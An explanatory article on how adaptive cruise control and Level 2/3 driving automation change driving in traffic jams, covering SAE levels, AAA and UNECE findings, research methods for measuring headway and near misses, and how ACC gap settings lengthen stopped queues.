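# How driver assistance and automation change driving in traffic jams

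## What driver assistance does in a traffic jam

In a traffic jam, vehicles arrive faster than they can get through, so drivers slow down, close up and often stop. They mostly follow the car ahead, braking and creeping forward when it does and keeping to the lane, sometimes for an hour. Many new cars can do much of this work. Some keep a gap to the car ahead and stop and restart with it. Others also steer, and a very small number drive themselves through the jam while the person in the driver's seat looks at something else.

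About half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 could steer and control their speed at the same time, up from less than 1% ten years earlier, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of its yearly review of electric cars. Other estimates are lower, probably because analysts differ on which cars they count. Berg Insight, a market research firm, put the 2025 share at 35.6%, as reported by Computer Weekly. For China, Li's *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (2026) gives 70% of new passenger cars sold since the start of 2026. For the five largest European markets, JATO's *Self driving tech outpaces policy* gives 35% in 2025, up from 22% in 2022.

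These counts include systems that do not work down to a standstill, so they are little use in a jam. A more relevant figure is the 78.9% of China's new-energy cars (mostly battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids) that had cruise control that works across the full speed range, according to ChinaEVHome's *L2+ ADAS in 87.4% of China’s New Energy Passenger Cars in Jan-April* (2026).

### How a jam forms

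Most jams start at a bottleneck, a place that can carry fewer vehicles per hour than the road leading to it, such as a lane closure, a busy merge or a crash. If 4,000 vehicles an hour arrive at roadworks that let 3,000 through, the queue grows backwards from the roadworks by 1,000 vehicles every hour. It begins to shrink only when arrivals fall below 3,000 an hour, so a jam can outlast the rush that caused it.

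Dense traffic can also jam when nothing blocks the road. One driver brakes lightly. The driver behind reacts a moment late and has to brake slightly harder, the next one harder again, until some way back a car stops. Cars pull away from the front of the stopped bunch while others join at its tail, so the bunch moves backwards along the road as a stop-and-go wave. Whether the braking grows or fades along the line depends on how each car follows the one in front (engineers call a line of cars in which it fades "string stable"). A system that takes over car-following can therefore change the jam as well as the driver's workload.

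### Who is driving at each level

The engineering body SAE International sets out the usual vocabulary in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts systems into numbered levels. The levels don't cover warning systems because these do none of the driving. Crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking can accompany a system at any level.

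Adaptive cruise control (ACC) controls speed to keep a set gap to the car ahead. Alone, it is a Level 1 system, because the driver still steers. "Full-range" ACC works down to a standstill, while other versions switch off at low speed. ACC combined with lane centring, which steers the car along the middle of its lane, is a Level 2 system, or supervised assistance. The car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Traffic jam assist is Level 2 assistance that works in slow, stop-and-go traffic. Some versions work only up to about 25 mph (40 km/h), and others work up to motorway speed.

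At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions. The driver may look away but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 car needs no human to take over within its set area or conditions. Robotaxis are the main example, with about 8,000 worldwide in 2025, according to the IEA.

The most important distinction in a traffic jam is between Level 2 and Level 3, although cars at the two levels may look identical from the next lane for minutes at a time. SAE (2022), in its chart for the general public, tells users of Level 2 features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor." Users of Level 3 features are not driving, according to the SAE chart, even when they are in the driver's seat.

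### Time headway and time to collision

Time headway describes how closely one car follows another. It is the distance to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed. A car travelling at 5 m/s (18 km/h), 10 m behind another, has a headway of 2 s, the time it needs to reach the spot where the leader's rear bumper is now.

The distance in that example runs from the leader's rear bumper to the follower's front bumper. TU Delft's *Variables*, a chapter of a course on traffic flow, calls the resulting time the net time headway. Other engineers measure from front bumper to front bumper, which adds the length of a car. The University of Idaho's teaching material calls this longer time the "headway" and the shorter one the "gap". The choice matters more in a jam than on an open motorway, because a car 4.5 m long adds 0.9 s at 5 m/s but only 0.15 s at 30 m/s. At a standstill, headway is undefined,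 because it is distance divided by speed and the speed is zero.

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. If a car is 30 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, the TTC is 3 s. The measure dates back to Hayward in 1971, according to *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023). It assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed and heading, so two cars travelling 3 m apart at the same speed have no TTC. Headway does reflect how close they are, because it indicates how little time the follower would have if the leader braked. Researchers often count a TTC below 1.5 s as a conflict that could have led to a crash, a threshold that *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020) takes from the US Federal Highway Administration.

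### One car through a jam

A car is travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway with a queue ahead. The driver is responsible at every step that follows, whether the car has no assistance, ACC or Level 2. The level of assistance affects how much of the steering, accelerating and braking the driver does.

As the car approaches a traffic jam, an unaided driver has to notice the brake lights, judge how fast the gap is shrinking and brake in time. ACC starts braking once its sensors detect the slower car ahead, while the driver steers and checks that the braking is enough. With Level 2, the car steers as well as brakes, leaving the driver to check both. Level 3 may not be available yet because the car may be going too fast. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for motorways, worked in dense traffic at up to 95 km/h, so someone approaching the queue at 110 km/h would still have been driving,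 with or without Level 2 assistance.

Checking the system takes effort. For its *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), the American Automobile Association drove five Level 2 cars through heavy traffic on Los Angeles motorways for 81 hours, at an average of 21 mph. Its test drivers judged 43 times that a car had slowed inadequately, or about once every 40 miles.

In a traffic jam, a driver without assistance chooses a gap to the car ahead and keeps correcting it. With ACC or Level 2, the driver chooses from a few settings and the system holds the gap. *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024), which sets the United Nations rules for approving Level 2 systems, requires a car either to display the chosen headway permanently or to inform the driver at first use that it is set below 2 s. In AAA's trial runs, so many other cars cut in at longer settings that the drivers used the closest available setting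 in four of the five cars. At Level 3, the system keeps the gap and the driver can stop watching it.

When the queue stops, an unaided driver has to brake and hold the car still. Full-range ACC and traffic jam assist do both. Some ACC systems switch off at low speed, so the driver has to finish braking. A Level 3 system stops the car without the driver having to watch the road.

In AAA's test, ACC failed to resume after a stop 71 times, and 70 of those failures were in the three cars whose systems required hands on the wheel. A car that sits still while the queue moves away is less dangerous than one that fails to brake, but the driver has to notice and press the accelerator. Sometimes the car has to wait for the driver, because UNECE rules forbid a Level 2 system to move off by itself after automatic emergency braking has stopped the car. In ordinary stop-and-go traffic, a Level 3 system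 restarts by itself.

When a car from the next lane moves into the gap ahead (a cut-in), an attentive driver may have noticed its indicator or a turning front wheel and eased off early. With ACC or Level 2, the driver watches whether the system reacts in time and brakes if it does not. Cut-ins were the most common problem in AAA's test, with 199 inadequate responses by the system, and the driver stepped in for 90% of them. At Level 3, the system has to handle the cut-in because the driver may not be looking.

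In a Level 2 car approved under UNECE's rules, a driver who brakes harder than the system cancels its speed control, whereas pressing the accelerator only overrides it temporarily. After braking this hard for a cut-in, the driver has to control speed by foot until switching the speed control back on. AAA observed that drivers can miss the icons and sounds that mark a deactivation, particularly when looking at the road, and may then believe that a system is working when it is not.

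When traffic speeds up at the head of the jam, an unaided driver accelerates with it. ACC and Level 2 systems return the car to the speed the driver set, unless the jam assist works only at low speeds, in which case the driver has to take over as the road clears. A Level 3 jam system is not permitted to operate in free-flowing traffic, so it issues a takeover request, the signal that the driver must resume driving. Drive Pilot gave 10 seconds' warning. According to the IEA, the manufacturer is legally responsible while a Level 3 system is active.

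### Hands off, eyes on

Level 2 systems come in two kinds. A hands-on system requires the driver to keep hold of the wheel, and typically checks this with a torque sensor in the steering. If it detects no hands, the car alerts the driver and eventually switches the assistance off. A hands-off system lets the driver let go in most conditions, usually only on motorways that the manufacturer has mapped. According to the IEA, 10% of cars sold in China in 2025 and 6% of those sold in the United States had hands-off systems.

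A driver using a hands-off Level 2 system still needs to watch the road, because the system can fail without detecting that it has failed. It may not recognise a stopped vehicle or a faded lane marking, and then no alert sounds. *Levels of Automation*, an explanation from the US car industry's association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, therefore requires the driver to be ready to take control "with or without warning". Taking hands off the wheel delays the driver's response by a fraction of a second, but a driver who looks away may not notice the problem at all.

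UNECE's 2024 text sets separate rules for the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, the system must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds with hands off, or up to 10 seconds if it can confirm that the driver is not looking away. It must also prompt the driver to look back at the road after 5 seconds of looking elsewhere. The text sets no such deadlines below 10 km/h, the speed of a crawling queue.

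In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed amendments that would allow hands-off driving on motorways if the system checks that the driver is looking ahead, and sent them on for a vote in June. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, Norway's delegate was concerned that the changes might bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a camera can detect where a driver is looking but not whether the driver is thinking about the road. UNECE acknowledges this in the introduction to its regulation.

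### A better system and a safer driver

In AAA's tests, drivers had to intervene every 24 minutes on average in the hands-off cars and every 8 minutes in the hands-on cars. One group had two models and the other three, so the difference may owe more to the particular cars and their maps than to whether drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. The results also don't show how owners would behave on the way home from work, because AAA had told its drivers to stay alert and they were there to find faults.

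That owner may use the 24 minutes in ways that show behavioural adaptation, a change in how people drive that follows the introduction of a system and that its designers did not intend. A driver who rests a foot while ACC works the pedals is using it as intended, but one who starts answering messages because the car has coped with every jam this month has adapted. UNECE expects that the better the system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and to supervise it less over time.

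A test of the system alone cannot show whether a better system means fewer situations go wrong, because its driver may become less watchful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system leaves 300 situations a year to its driver, who misses 1 in 100, so three go wrong. A better system leaves only 100, but its driver has grown used to having nothing to do and misses 3 in 100, so three still go wrong. If the second driver stayed as watchful as the first, only one would. Finding out whether drivers stay watchful on real roads requires recording them as well as the cars.

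## How researchers measure driving in congestion

A naturalistic study records people on their ordinary trips, without instructions from an experimenter. Researchers fit a car with cameras and a data logger that start with the engine, and the driver keeps the car for weeks or months. *Do adaptive cruise control and lane keeping systems make the longitudinal vehicle control safer?* (Varotto, Mons and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from ten drivers in the Netherlands, who covered about 12,400 km each. Eight cameras filmed the surrounding traffic, the dashboard and the driver's face, body and feet. The logger recorded speed, acceleration, pedal use and the state of each assistance system, and a ninth camera measured the distance to the vehicle ahead.

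Some researchers equip people's own cars with instruments, and others lend them cars. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, AAA's research charity, published a study that used data from one group who drove their own Level 2 cars for a year and another who drove borrowed ones for a month. Owners usually know their system well, but borrowers may still be learning what theirs can do.

Naturalistic recordings come closest to showing how people drive when nobody is directing them. But researchers control neither the route nor the traffic, so they cannot see what the same driver would have done in the same jam with the system off.

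### Why "on" and "off" mean different traffic

Researchers can measure a system's effect by comparing driving with it on and off, but drivers choose when to switch it on, so the traffic and type of road may differ too. Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions*, note that drivers prefer to deactivate adaptive cruise control (ACC) in dense traffic and when changing lanes. Halin and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control Use*, set the traffic themselves in a simulator and found that drivers also had ACC on for a smaller share of the time in the most complex surroundings. In Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, a study of 47 vehicles, most Level 2 use was on motorways.

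A hypothetical example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose drivers keep a headway, measured bumper to bumper, of 1.8 s in free-flowing traffic and 1.2 s in jams, whether or not they use the system, and that they use it mostly when traffic flows freely.

| System | Time in free flow (1.8 s) | Time in jams (1.2 s) | Average headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.68 s |
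| Off | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.44 s |

The system appears to lengthen headways by 0.24 s, although it has no effect on them. Collecting more data would not correct this error, because a thousand drivers with these habits would produce the same 0.24 s difference.

The error can also hide a real effect. In *Driving characteristics and adaptive cruise control*, Schakel, Gorter and colleagues (2017) recorded eight people in their own cars for four to five weeks. With ACC on, the drivers spent 77% of the time in free flow and 4% in congestion. With it off, they spent 63% in free flow and 17% in congestion. They kept longer headways in congestion than in free flow, the reverse of the invented example. Within each traffic state, the average headway was longer with ACC on, by 0.16 s in free flow and 0.22 s in both heavier states. Pooling the three states, weighted by the hours spent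 in each, reduces the difference to about 0.12 s, because the manual driving included more of the long headways found in congestion.

The measuring method may partly explain those long headways. The researchers excluded gaps of more than 50 m. At 100 km/h a gap of 50 m is a headway of 1.8 s, so the free-flow average left out anything longer, while at 30 km/h headways of up to 6 s still counted.

### Separating the system from the traffic

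Matching on speed means comparing driving with the system on and off only at similar speeds. Schakel and colleagues averaged each car's speed over a minute and called the traffic free above 100 km/h, saturated from 60 to 100 km/h and congested below 60 km/h. In the invented example, matching removes the error entirely, because it compares 1.8 s with 1.8 s and 1.2 s with 1.2 s.

A single speed band can contain different traffic conditions. Traffic below 60 km/h may be rolling steadily at 50 km/h or stopping every hundred metres. Suppose drivers stay 1.3 s behind the vehicle ahead in rolling traffic and 1.1 s in stop-and-go traffic, with or without the system, but use the system only in rolling traffic. If their manual driving is split evenly between the two conditions, their gap averages 1.2 s without the system and 1.3 s with it, so matching by speed band still leaves a false effect of 0.1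 s. Narrower bands reduce this error but leave less data in each.

Cautious people may use a system more, so researchers also compare each driver's behaviour with the system on and off. Imagine that one driver always keeps a headway of 2 s and has ACC on for 80% of the time, while another always keeps 1 s and has it on for 20%. If both drive for equally long, the pooled average is 1.8 s with ACC on and 1.2 s with it off, though neither driver ever changes headway. Comparing within drivers correctly shows no difference. It doesn't control for traffic, since the same person may switch ACC off whenever the road fills up, so researchers usually match traffic conditions as well. Doing both greatly reduces the usable data. Schakel and colleagues required at least five minutes of driving with ACC on and five with it off, from the same person in the same traffic state, and only three of their eight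 drivers had enough data in congestion.

A mixed-effects model makes these adjustments in a single calculation. A simple version for headway would be:

headway = a + b × (system on) + c × speed + d × traffic density + driver's offset + error

Here "system on" is 1 when the system is on and 0 when it is off, and b is the effect the researchers want to estimate. The coefficients a to d are the same for all drivers (fixed effects), but each driver also has a personal offset from the average (a random effect). Including the offset also avoids treating a thousand observations of one driver as observations of a thousand people.

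Varotto, Mons and colleagues divided motorway driving into 10-second intervals and selected those with a bumper-to-bumper headway longer than 1 s. They then used a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes to estimate the probability that the headway would be shorter than 1 s in the next interval. The model adjusted for current headway, acceleration and whether the car was closing on a slower one, and included a separate offset for each trip. After these adjustments, a short headway was less likely when ACC and lane centring were on.

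A statistical model can adjust only for what the equipment recorded. If a driver sees brake lights half a kilometre ahead and switches ACC off, the logger records the switch but not the reason. Varotto, Mons and colleagues had traffic density data only near road sensors, and they kept only stretches where the lane, system state and settings stayed the same for more than 20 seconds. This made the intervals comparable but excluded the important moments around a switch. Varotto and colleagues cite an earlier road study by Pauwelussen and Feenstra, in which headway fell below 1 s in 32% of cases in the 10 seconds before drivers deactivated ACC and in 65% in the 10 seconds after. A simple on/off comparison counts those later seconds as manual driving, even though they follow directly from using ACC.

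### Deciding for the driver

Researchers can avoid much of the bias that comes from drivers choosing when to use a system by controlling when it is available. Varotto, Mons and colleagues told their drivers to drive manually for a month and then to use the systems as they saw fit for two months. Comparing all driving in the two periods, rather than driving with the systems on and off, removes this bias. Short headways were less common in the second period. This comparison tends to understate a system's effect while it is on, because the second period includes some manual driving. A change of season between the periods could also affect the result.

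Instrumented cars on fixed routes give researchers more control. Everyone drives the same roads, usually once with the system and once without it. The car records speed, distance and pedal use, and an observer may note what happens around it. In one experiment, by Várhelyi and colleagues, twelve people provided complete data from a prototype Level 2 car. Researchers can choose the route and time of day but cannot reproduce the same traffic jam for each drive, and people may drive more carefully than usual with an observer in the car.

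On a closed track, researchers can repeat the traffic as well. A lead car follows a set pattern of speeds, for example slowing from 50 to 30 km/h and then speeding up again, while a line of cars follows on ACC. Satellite positioning records each car's position and speed, and the team can repeat the same braking at every headway setting. These tests can show whether braking grows or fades along the line. They reveal little about how drivers behave, because drivers have no other lane to move into, no reason to switch the system off, and nobody cutting in.

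Researchers use "Wizard of Oz" cars to study how people behave in a car that seems to drive itself, before such a car exists or is safe to lend out. A hidden human, often behind a partition or using a second set of controls, drives while the participant believes the car is automated. The researchers choose when to issue a takeover request and record where participants look, what they are doing and how long they take to respond. These experiments simulate Level 3 driving on real roads, with real motion. They can't test the automation itself, because the hidden driver brakes, follows and anticipates like a person, and they work only if the participant believes the car is driving itself.

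### Simulators and the road

A driving simulator lets researchers control everything outside the car and stage events too dangerous for a real road. In the Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022), 48 people each drove four times in a car body on a moving platform, in front of a curved screen. One group had no assistance, and the other groups had lane-keeping assist, a form of ACC designed to communicate with other cars, or both. During the first and last drives, either a deer ran into the road or a barrel rolled across it.

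In the experiment, 81% of drivers hit the deer and 85% hit the barrel. Obstacles this hard to avoid make it difficult to tell a helpful system from a useless one, particularly with 12 people in each group. The experiment also took place in light traffic at around 40 mph (64 km/h), so its results do not apply directly to traffic jams.

Small programming details in a simulator can also affect results. In another Federal Highway Administration experiment, the brake lights of the simulated car ahead came on 1.9 s late. Drivers in the comparison group crashed more often, but they also spent longer looking at the display in the centre of the dashboard, so the researchers could not rule out distraction as the cause.

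Researchers judge simulators by their absolute and relative validity. A simulator has absolute validity if people drive in it with the same measured values as on the road, such as the same headway in seconds. Relative validity requires only that a change, such as switching ACC on, has an effect in the same direction as on the road. The evidence on headway supports relative validity, as Schakel and colleagues cite both simulator and road studies that found longer headways with ACC. The findings on speed are less consistent. Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis, cited by Halin and colleagues, found that people drove faster with ACC in a simulator, whereas a European road study by Malta and colleagues found no effect on average speed.

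Simulator findings about attention may carry over to real roads least well. Several simulator studies found that people using assistance responded later to emergencies. But Weaver and colleagues found that people driving a research car on a real road were more alert with automation than without it, and their minds wandered somewhat less. One possible explanation, suggested by the Federal Highway Administration, is that people new to a system test its limits in a simulator, where a mistake does no harm, and take extra care on a road. That is plausible, but the simulator studies measured response times while the road study measured alertness. The studies also used different systems, and no participant drove the same traffic jam both in a simulator and on a road.

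Nausea also causes some participants to leave simulator studies. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025), a second paper on the experiment by Halin and colleagues, reports that two of 31 recruits withdrew for this reason.

### Filming traffic from above

Instruments inside a car record its driver in detail but detect only the nearest vehicles. To see how a whole stream of traffic moves, researchers film it from above and extract each vehicle's trajectory, which is its position at every moment. *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers for Traffic Stabilization* (2020) describes a US programme, NGSIM, that used cameras overlooking a few roads to record vehicle positions every tenth of a second. NGSIM was designed to study ordinary traffic, not cars with driver assistance.

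The Third Generation Simulation (TGSIM) project sent cars with known driver assistance or automation systems into traffic and filmed them together with the surrounding traffic. *Third Generation Simulation (TGSIM) Data* (Talebpour, Mahmassani and Hamdar, 2024) describes six weekday recordings, each two or three hours long.

| Place and date | Cameras | Road filmed | Test cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-294 near Chicago, 5 October 2021 | Helicopter following the cars | 4.8 km | Two Level 2 cars |
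| I-90/I-94, Chicago, 6 October 2021 | Hovering helicopter | About 0.6 km each way | Two Level 2 cars |
| I-294 near Chicago, 18 October 2021 | Helicopter following the cars | 4.8 km | Three cars in a line on full-range ACC |
| I-90/I-94, Chicago, 27 May 2022 | Helicopter following the cars | 4.0 km | Three Level 2 cars |
| I-395, Washington, 26 January 2023 | Six cameras on three overpasses | 0.5 km | Two Level 2 cars |
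| Foggy Bottom, Washington, 4 May 2023 | Twelve cameras on five buildings | Streets around one block | One car labelled Level 3 |

The hovering helicopter filmed a fixed stretch of road, which made the images easier to process. But the traffic was so heavy that the two test cars took a long time to circle back, and the camera caught them only nine times in two hours. So when the team filmed I-90/I-94 again in May 2022, it had the helicopter follow the cars, as it had on I-294. Ammourah, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to the Third Generation Simulation Dataset*, explain that this gives a long record of each test car as it passes from free-flowing traffic into a jam, but other vehicles enter and leave the frame. In Washington, where flying is restricted, the team used fixed cameras.

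To turn the video into trajectories, software splits it into still images, draws a box around every vehicle it detects, and links each vehicle's boxes from one image to the next. It then uses fixed features such as lane markings to line each image up with a reference picture of the road, and converts pixels into metres. Finally, it smooths the positions, and the researchers inspect the results by hand.

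The smoothing is necessary because small errors in position produce large errors in speed. If the software places a car 10 cm too far forward in one image, its calculated speed over that tenth of a second is 1 m/s too high. But too much smoothing can erase real braking. Overpasses on I-395 hid vehicles for several seconds. The team assumed that hidden vehicles kept a constant speed, so a car that braked and recovered under a bridge would appear not to have braked.

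Overhead video does not show where drivers look or whether their systems are on. The team knew what the test cars were doing, but not whether the drivers around them were using ACC. Talebpour and colleagues report that cars with Level 1 or Level 2 features made up about two thirds of US sales in early 2022, so when these data are used to compare "automated" with "human" vehicles, some of the "human" ones were probably using ACC too.

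Vehicle counts can also mislead. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists 21 Level 2 vehicles in the I-395 data, but the project used only two test cars there. The paper probably counts each pass as a separate vehicle, and 21 passes by two cars provide much weaker evidence about Level 2 systems in general than 21 different cars would.

### Counting near misses

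These methods record few crashes. The ten drivers in the study by Varotto, Mons and colleagues covered about 124,000 km in total, too little to expect even one serious crash. Researchers therefore count surrogate safety measures, which are events that are more common than crashes and seem to lead up to them. One is a low time to collision (TTC), which means that a crash will follow within seconds unless someone acts. Another is hard braking, which suggests that a driver reacted late.

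Even these events can be too rare to study in a small sample, especially those closest to a crash. Varotto and colleagues found a TTC below 3 s in only eight of 5,946 intervals with a slower vehicle ahead, and braking harder than 4 m/s² in 12 of 7,175 intervals, so they could not test statistically whether assistance affected either. Headways shorter than 1 s occurred in a third of the intervals with a vehicle ahead, but most headways that short are not close to a crash.

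How well a surrogate such as near misses predicts crashes depends on how often those events lead to crashes, which varies. A car 2.8 m behind another and closing at 2 m/s has a time to collision (TTC) of 1.4 s, as does a car 28 m behind and closing at 20 m/s. A collision in the first case, which is typical of a crawling queue, might dent a bumper, while one in the second could kill someone. Driver assistance may also change how often near misses become crashes, if drivers who rely on it become less watchful. A system that halves near misses therefore does not necessarily halve crashes.

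Whether a system appears to make driving safer can depend on which surrogate is measured. In the fixed-route experiment by Várhelyi and colleagues, the observer noted headways below 1 s seven times less often with the system on, but also noted more conflicts with other vehicles and more sudden braking. Surrogates are most useful for comparing similar events in similar traffic, and much less reliable for predicting how many crashes a system will prevent.

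### Few drivers, new cars and old software

Schakel and colleagues analysed almost 48 hours of driving, second by second, but only 58 minutes of it was in congestion with ACC on. The three drivers with usable data for congestion all kept longer headways with ACC, by 15% on average, but with only three people a difference of that size could easily be chance. More data from the same three drivers would not change this. The eight drivers in the study were also not typical, since seven were men and six were in their fifties. Varotto, Mons and colleagues found that short headways were less likely in one make of car than in the other, but only three people drove the Tesla and seven drove BMWs, so some of the difference may be due to the drivers.

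Drivers who work for the researchers are even less representative of ordinary use. AAA's drivers were looking for faults. On I-294, TGSIM's drivers asked their Level 2 cars to change lanes as soon as they had merged onto the motorway. That was a sensible way to film many automated lane changes in two hours, but it cannot show how often owners would request one. Endsley's six-month study of a Tesla is the extreme case, because the researcher was the only participant.

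Ordinary participants need time to get used to a system, so an experiment with a single session can miss changes in their behavior. In the four-drive simulator experiment, all groups looked at the road ahead for about the same share of the first drive. The groups differed only in later drives, as people using ACC began to look more at the road and less at the inside of the car.

In longer studies, researchers have to separate the effects of drivers getting used to the system from the effects of their getting used to everything else. For *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) repeated an experiment on drivers' mental workload before and after a period of naturalistic driving. The researchers caution that some changes over time may reflect drivers becoming comfortable with multitasking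 in the research car, regardless of its automation. A comparison group that drove the same car for as long without the system would help separate these effects.

The systems also change over time. Half of the cars in the study by Schakel and colleagues had ACC that did not work at low speed, which partly explains the 58 minutes. Manufacturers can now change how a car follows or brakes through a software update, so the same car may behave differently a year later. TGSIM's Level 2 cars ran software version 2020.48 or newer. Its "Level 3" car was a similar make and model running version 2021.4 or newer, and its driver remained responsible for safety and often had to take control. SAE's definitions class that as supervised driving, so the Foggy Bottom recording is not evidence about cars that let the driver look away.

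## The gap to the car ahead and the length of the queue

ACC systems generally aim for a gap that grows with speed. Engineers call this the constant-time-gap rule:

desired gap = standstill gap + time gap × speed

The gap is the distance from the leader's rear bumper to the follower's front bumper. The standstill gap is the distance left when both cars have stopped, and the driver adjusts the time gap with the following-distance button. The target gap is the standstill gap plus the time gap multiplied by the car's speed. With a standstill gap of 3 m and a time gap of 1.5 s, the target gap is 18 m at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and 48 m at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

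A simple control law turns this target into acceleration and braking:

acceleration = k1 × (actual gap − desired gap) + k2 × (leader's speed − own speed)

Engineers choose k1 and k2 to set how strongly the car responds. The gap term speeds the car up when it is too far back and slows it when it is too close. With this term alone, the car would still be travelling faster than its leader when it reached the desired gap, and would overshoot. The speed term prevents that by slowing the car whenever it is closing in. With the speed term alone, the car would match its leader's speed but could settle at any gap, even 2 m.

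Suppose k1 is 0.1 and k2 is 0.5, and the car above is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 m behind a leader doing 9 m/s. The gap is 2 m too long, which adds 0.2 m/s² to the car's acceleration. The car is closing at 1 m/s, which subtracts 0.5 m/s². The car therefore brakes gently, at 0.3 m/s², although it is still further back than it needs to be.

Cars on sale do not follow such a law exactly. In *Modeling Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) on Multi-Lane Facilities*, Yang, Badhrudeen and colleagues (2024) started from a law of this form and added a response delay and separate gains for accelerating and braking. When a petrol car speeds up after a slowdown, their model omits the gap term, so the simulated car matches the speed of the car ahead but leaves the extra gap open, as the real car did.

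### What the settings mean on the road

The same researchers list the time gaps, in seconds, that a petrol Toyota Corolla and an electric Hyundai Ioniq 5 kept at steady speed. The time gap is the bumper-to-bumper distance to the car ahead divided by speed.

| Car and speed | Short | Medium | Long | Extra long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corolla at 96 km/h | 1.18 | 1.78 | 2.16 | – |
| Corolla at 56 km/h | 1.64 | 2.47 | 2.51 | – |
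| Ioniq 5 at 96 km/h | 1.06 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 2.13 |
| Ioniq 5 at 56 km/h | 1.14 | 1.43 | 1.66 | 1.95 |

Under the constant-time-gap rule, these figures should rise a little at lower speed because the standstill gap makes up more of the total. The Ioniq's short setting fits the rule well, because its two gaps, 28.3 m and 17.7 m, imply a standstill gap of 3 m and a time gap of 0.95 s. The same calculation for the Corolla gives a standstill gap of 17 m, but Corollas in other tests stopped about 5 m behind the car ahead on this setting, so the Corolla's time gap probably lengthens as it slows.

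Under this rule, each car takes up its own length, plus the standstill gap, plus the time gap multiplied by speed. Dividing speed by that total gives the flow, the number of cars that pass a point each second. At motorway speed the time gap makes up most of the total, so it largely determines how many cars a lane can carry. In a stopped queue the time gap adds nothing, and the length of the queue depends on the standstill gap.

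The same system can therefore both raise the flow and lengthen the queue. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control*, found signs of both effects in experiments from around the world. On the shortest gap setting, ACC cars followed closely enough for a lane to carry more than 3,500 vehicles an hour, but stopped ACC cars could take up much more road than human-driven cars.

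### Gaps in ordinary driving

Schakel and colleagues measured gaps on their drivers' normal trips, using a camera image marked with distance bands. They told four of the eight drivers, who used ACC heavily, to leave it off for the last two weeks to get enough manual driving for comparison. Headway in the table is the bumper-to-bumper gap divided by speed, at speeds above 20 km/h.

| Traffic | Gap, ACC off / on | Headway, ACC off / on | Lane changes per hour, ACC off / on |
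|---|---|---|---|
| Free (above 100 km/h) | 30.5 / 35.1 m | 0.99 / 1.15 s | 77 / 62 |
| Saturated (60–100 km/h) | 23.1 / 30.0 m | 0.98 / 1.20 s | 67 / 42 |
| Congested (below 60 km/h) | 12.5 / 14.4 m | 1.42 / 1.64 s | not reported |

The saturated row matters most for capacity, because traffic in that state is close to breaking down. If every driver in a lane of 4.5 m cars kept the longer headway at 80 km/h, the flow would fall by about 16%. Real lanes also contain gaps longer than 50 m, which the researchers left out, so the actual loss would differ. The gaps were also steadier with ACC in free and saturated traffic, which may help prevent jams. In congestion, headways became steadier for some drivers and more variable for others.

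In saturated traffic, six drivers changed lanes 36% less often with ACC on, but the difference was not statistically significant, and at least one of them changed lanes more often. Their average choice of lane hardly changed, but some shifted towards slower lanes and others towards faster ones. Schakel and colleagues suggest that some settled in a slower lane and let ACC follow the car ahead, while others stayed in a faster lane to avoid the system's reaction to a lane change.

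### Stopped cars that take up more road

The congested row comes from only three drivers. For *ACC, queue storage, and worrisome news for cities*, Lapardhaja, Doig Godier and colleagues (2024), from Berkeley and Florida Atlantic University, staged slow traffic on quiet roads. They drove three Corollas in a line in Florida and an Ioniq 5 behind a petrol car in California, all on ACC. The lead car slowed from a free-flow speed to 72, 56, 40 or 24 km/h or to a stop, held that speed for about 10 seconds, and sped up again. The team repeated each combination of speeds and gap setting at least 12 times and obtained 1,264 measurements of steady following.

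At the same speed in congestion, the ACC cars mostly took up more road than cars with human drivers. The table shows this for stopped traffic. Road per car is the distance from one car's front bumper to the next car's front bumper, so it includes the length of a car.

| Driver or system | Stopped cars per km of lane | Road per car | Queue of 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 138 | 7.2 m | 725 m |
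| Corolla, short setting | 106 | 9.4 m | 943 m |
| Corolla, medium | 97 | 10.3 m | 1,031 m |
| Corolla, long | 88 | 11.4 m | 1,136 m |
| Ioniq 5, long | 130 | 7.7 m | 769 m |
| Ioniq 5, extra long | 133 | 7.5 m | 752 m |

On its short and medium settings, the Ioniq stopped about as far back as the Corollas, so its longest settings produced the shortest queues. In one run on the short setting, it stopped 0.9 s after its leader and took up 10.3 m of road. On the extra-long setting, it kept rolling for 6.3 s after its leader stopped and took up 7.4 m. The researchers attribute this to the gradual braking of its electric motor.

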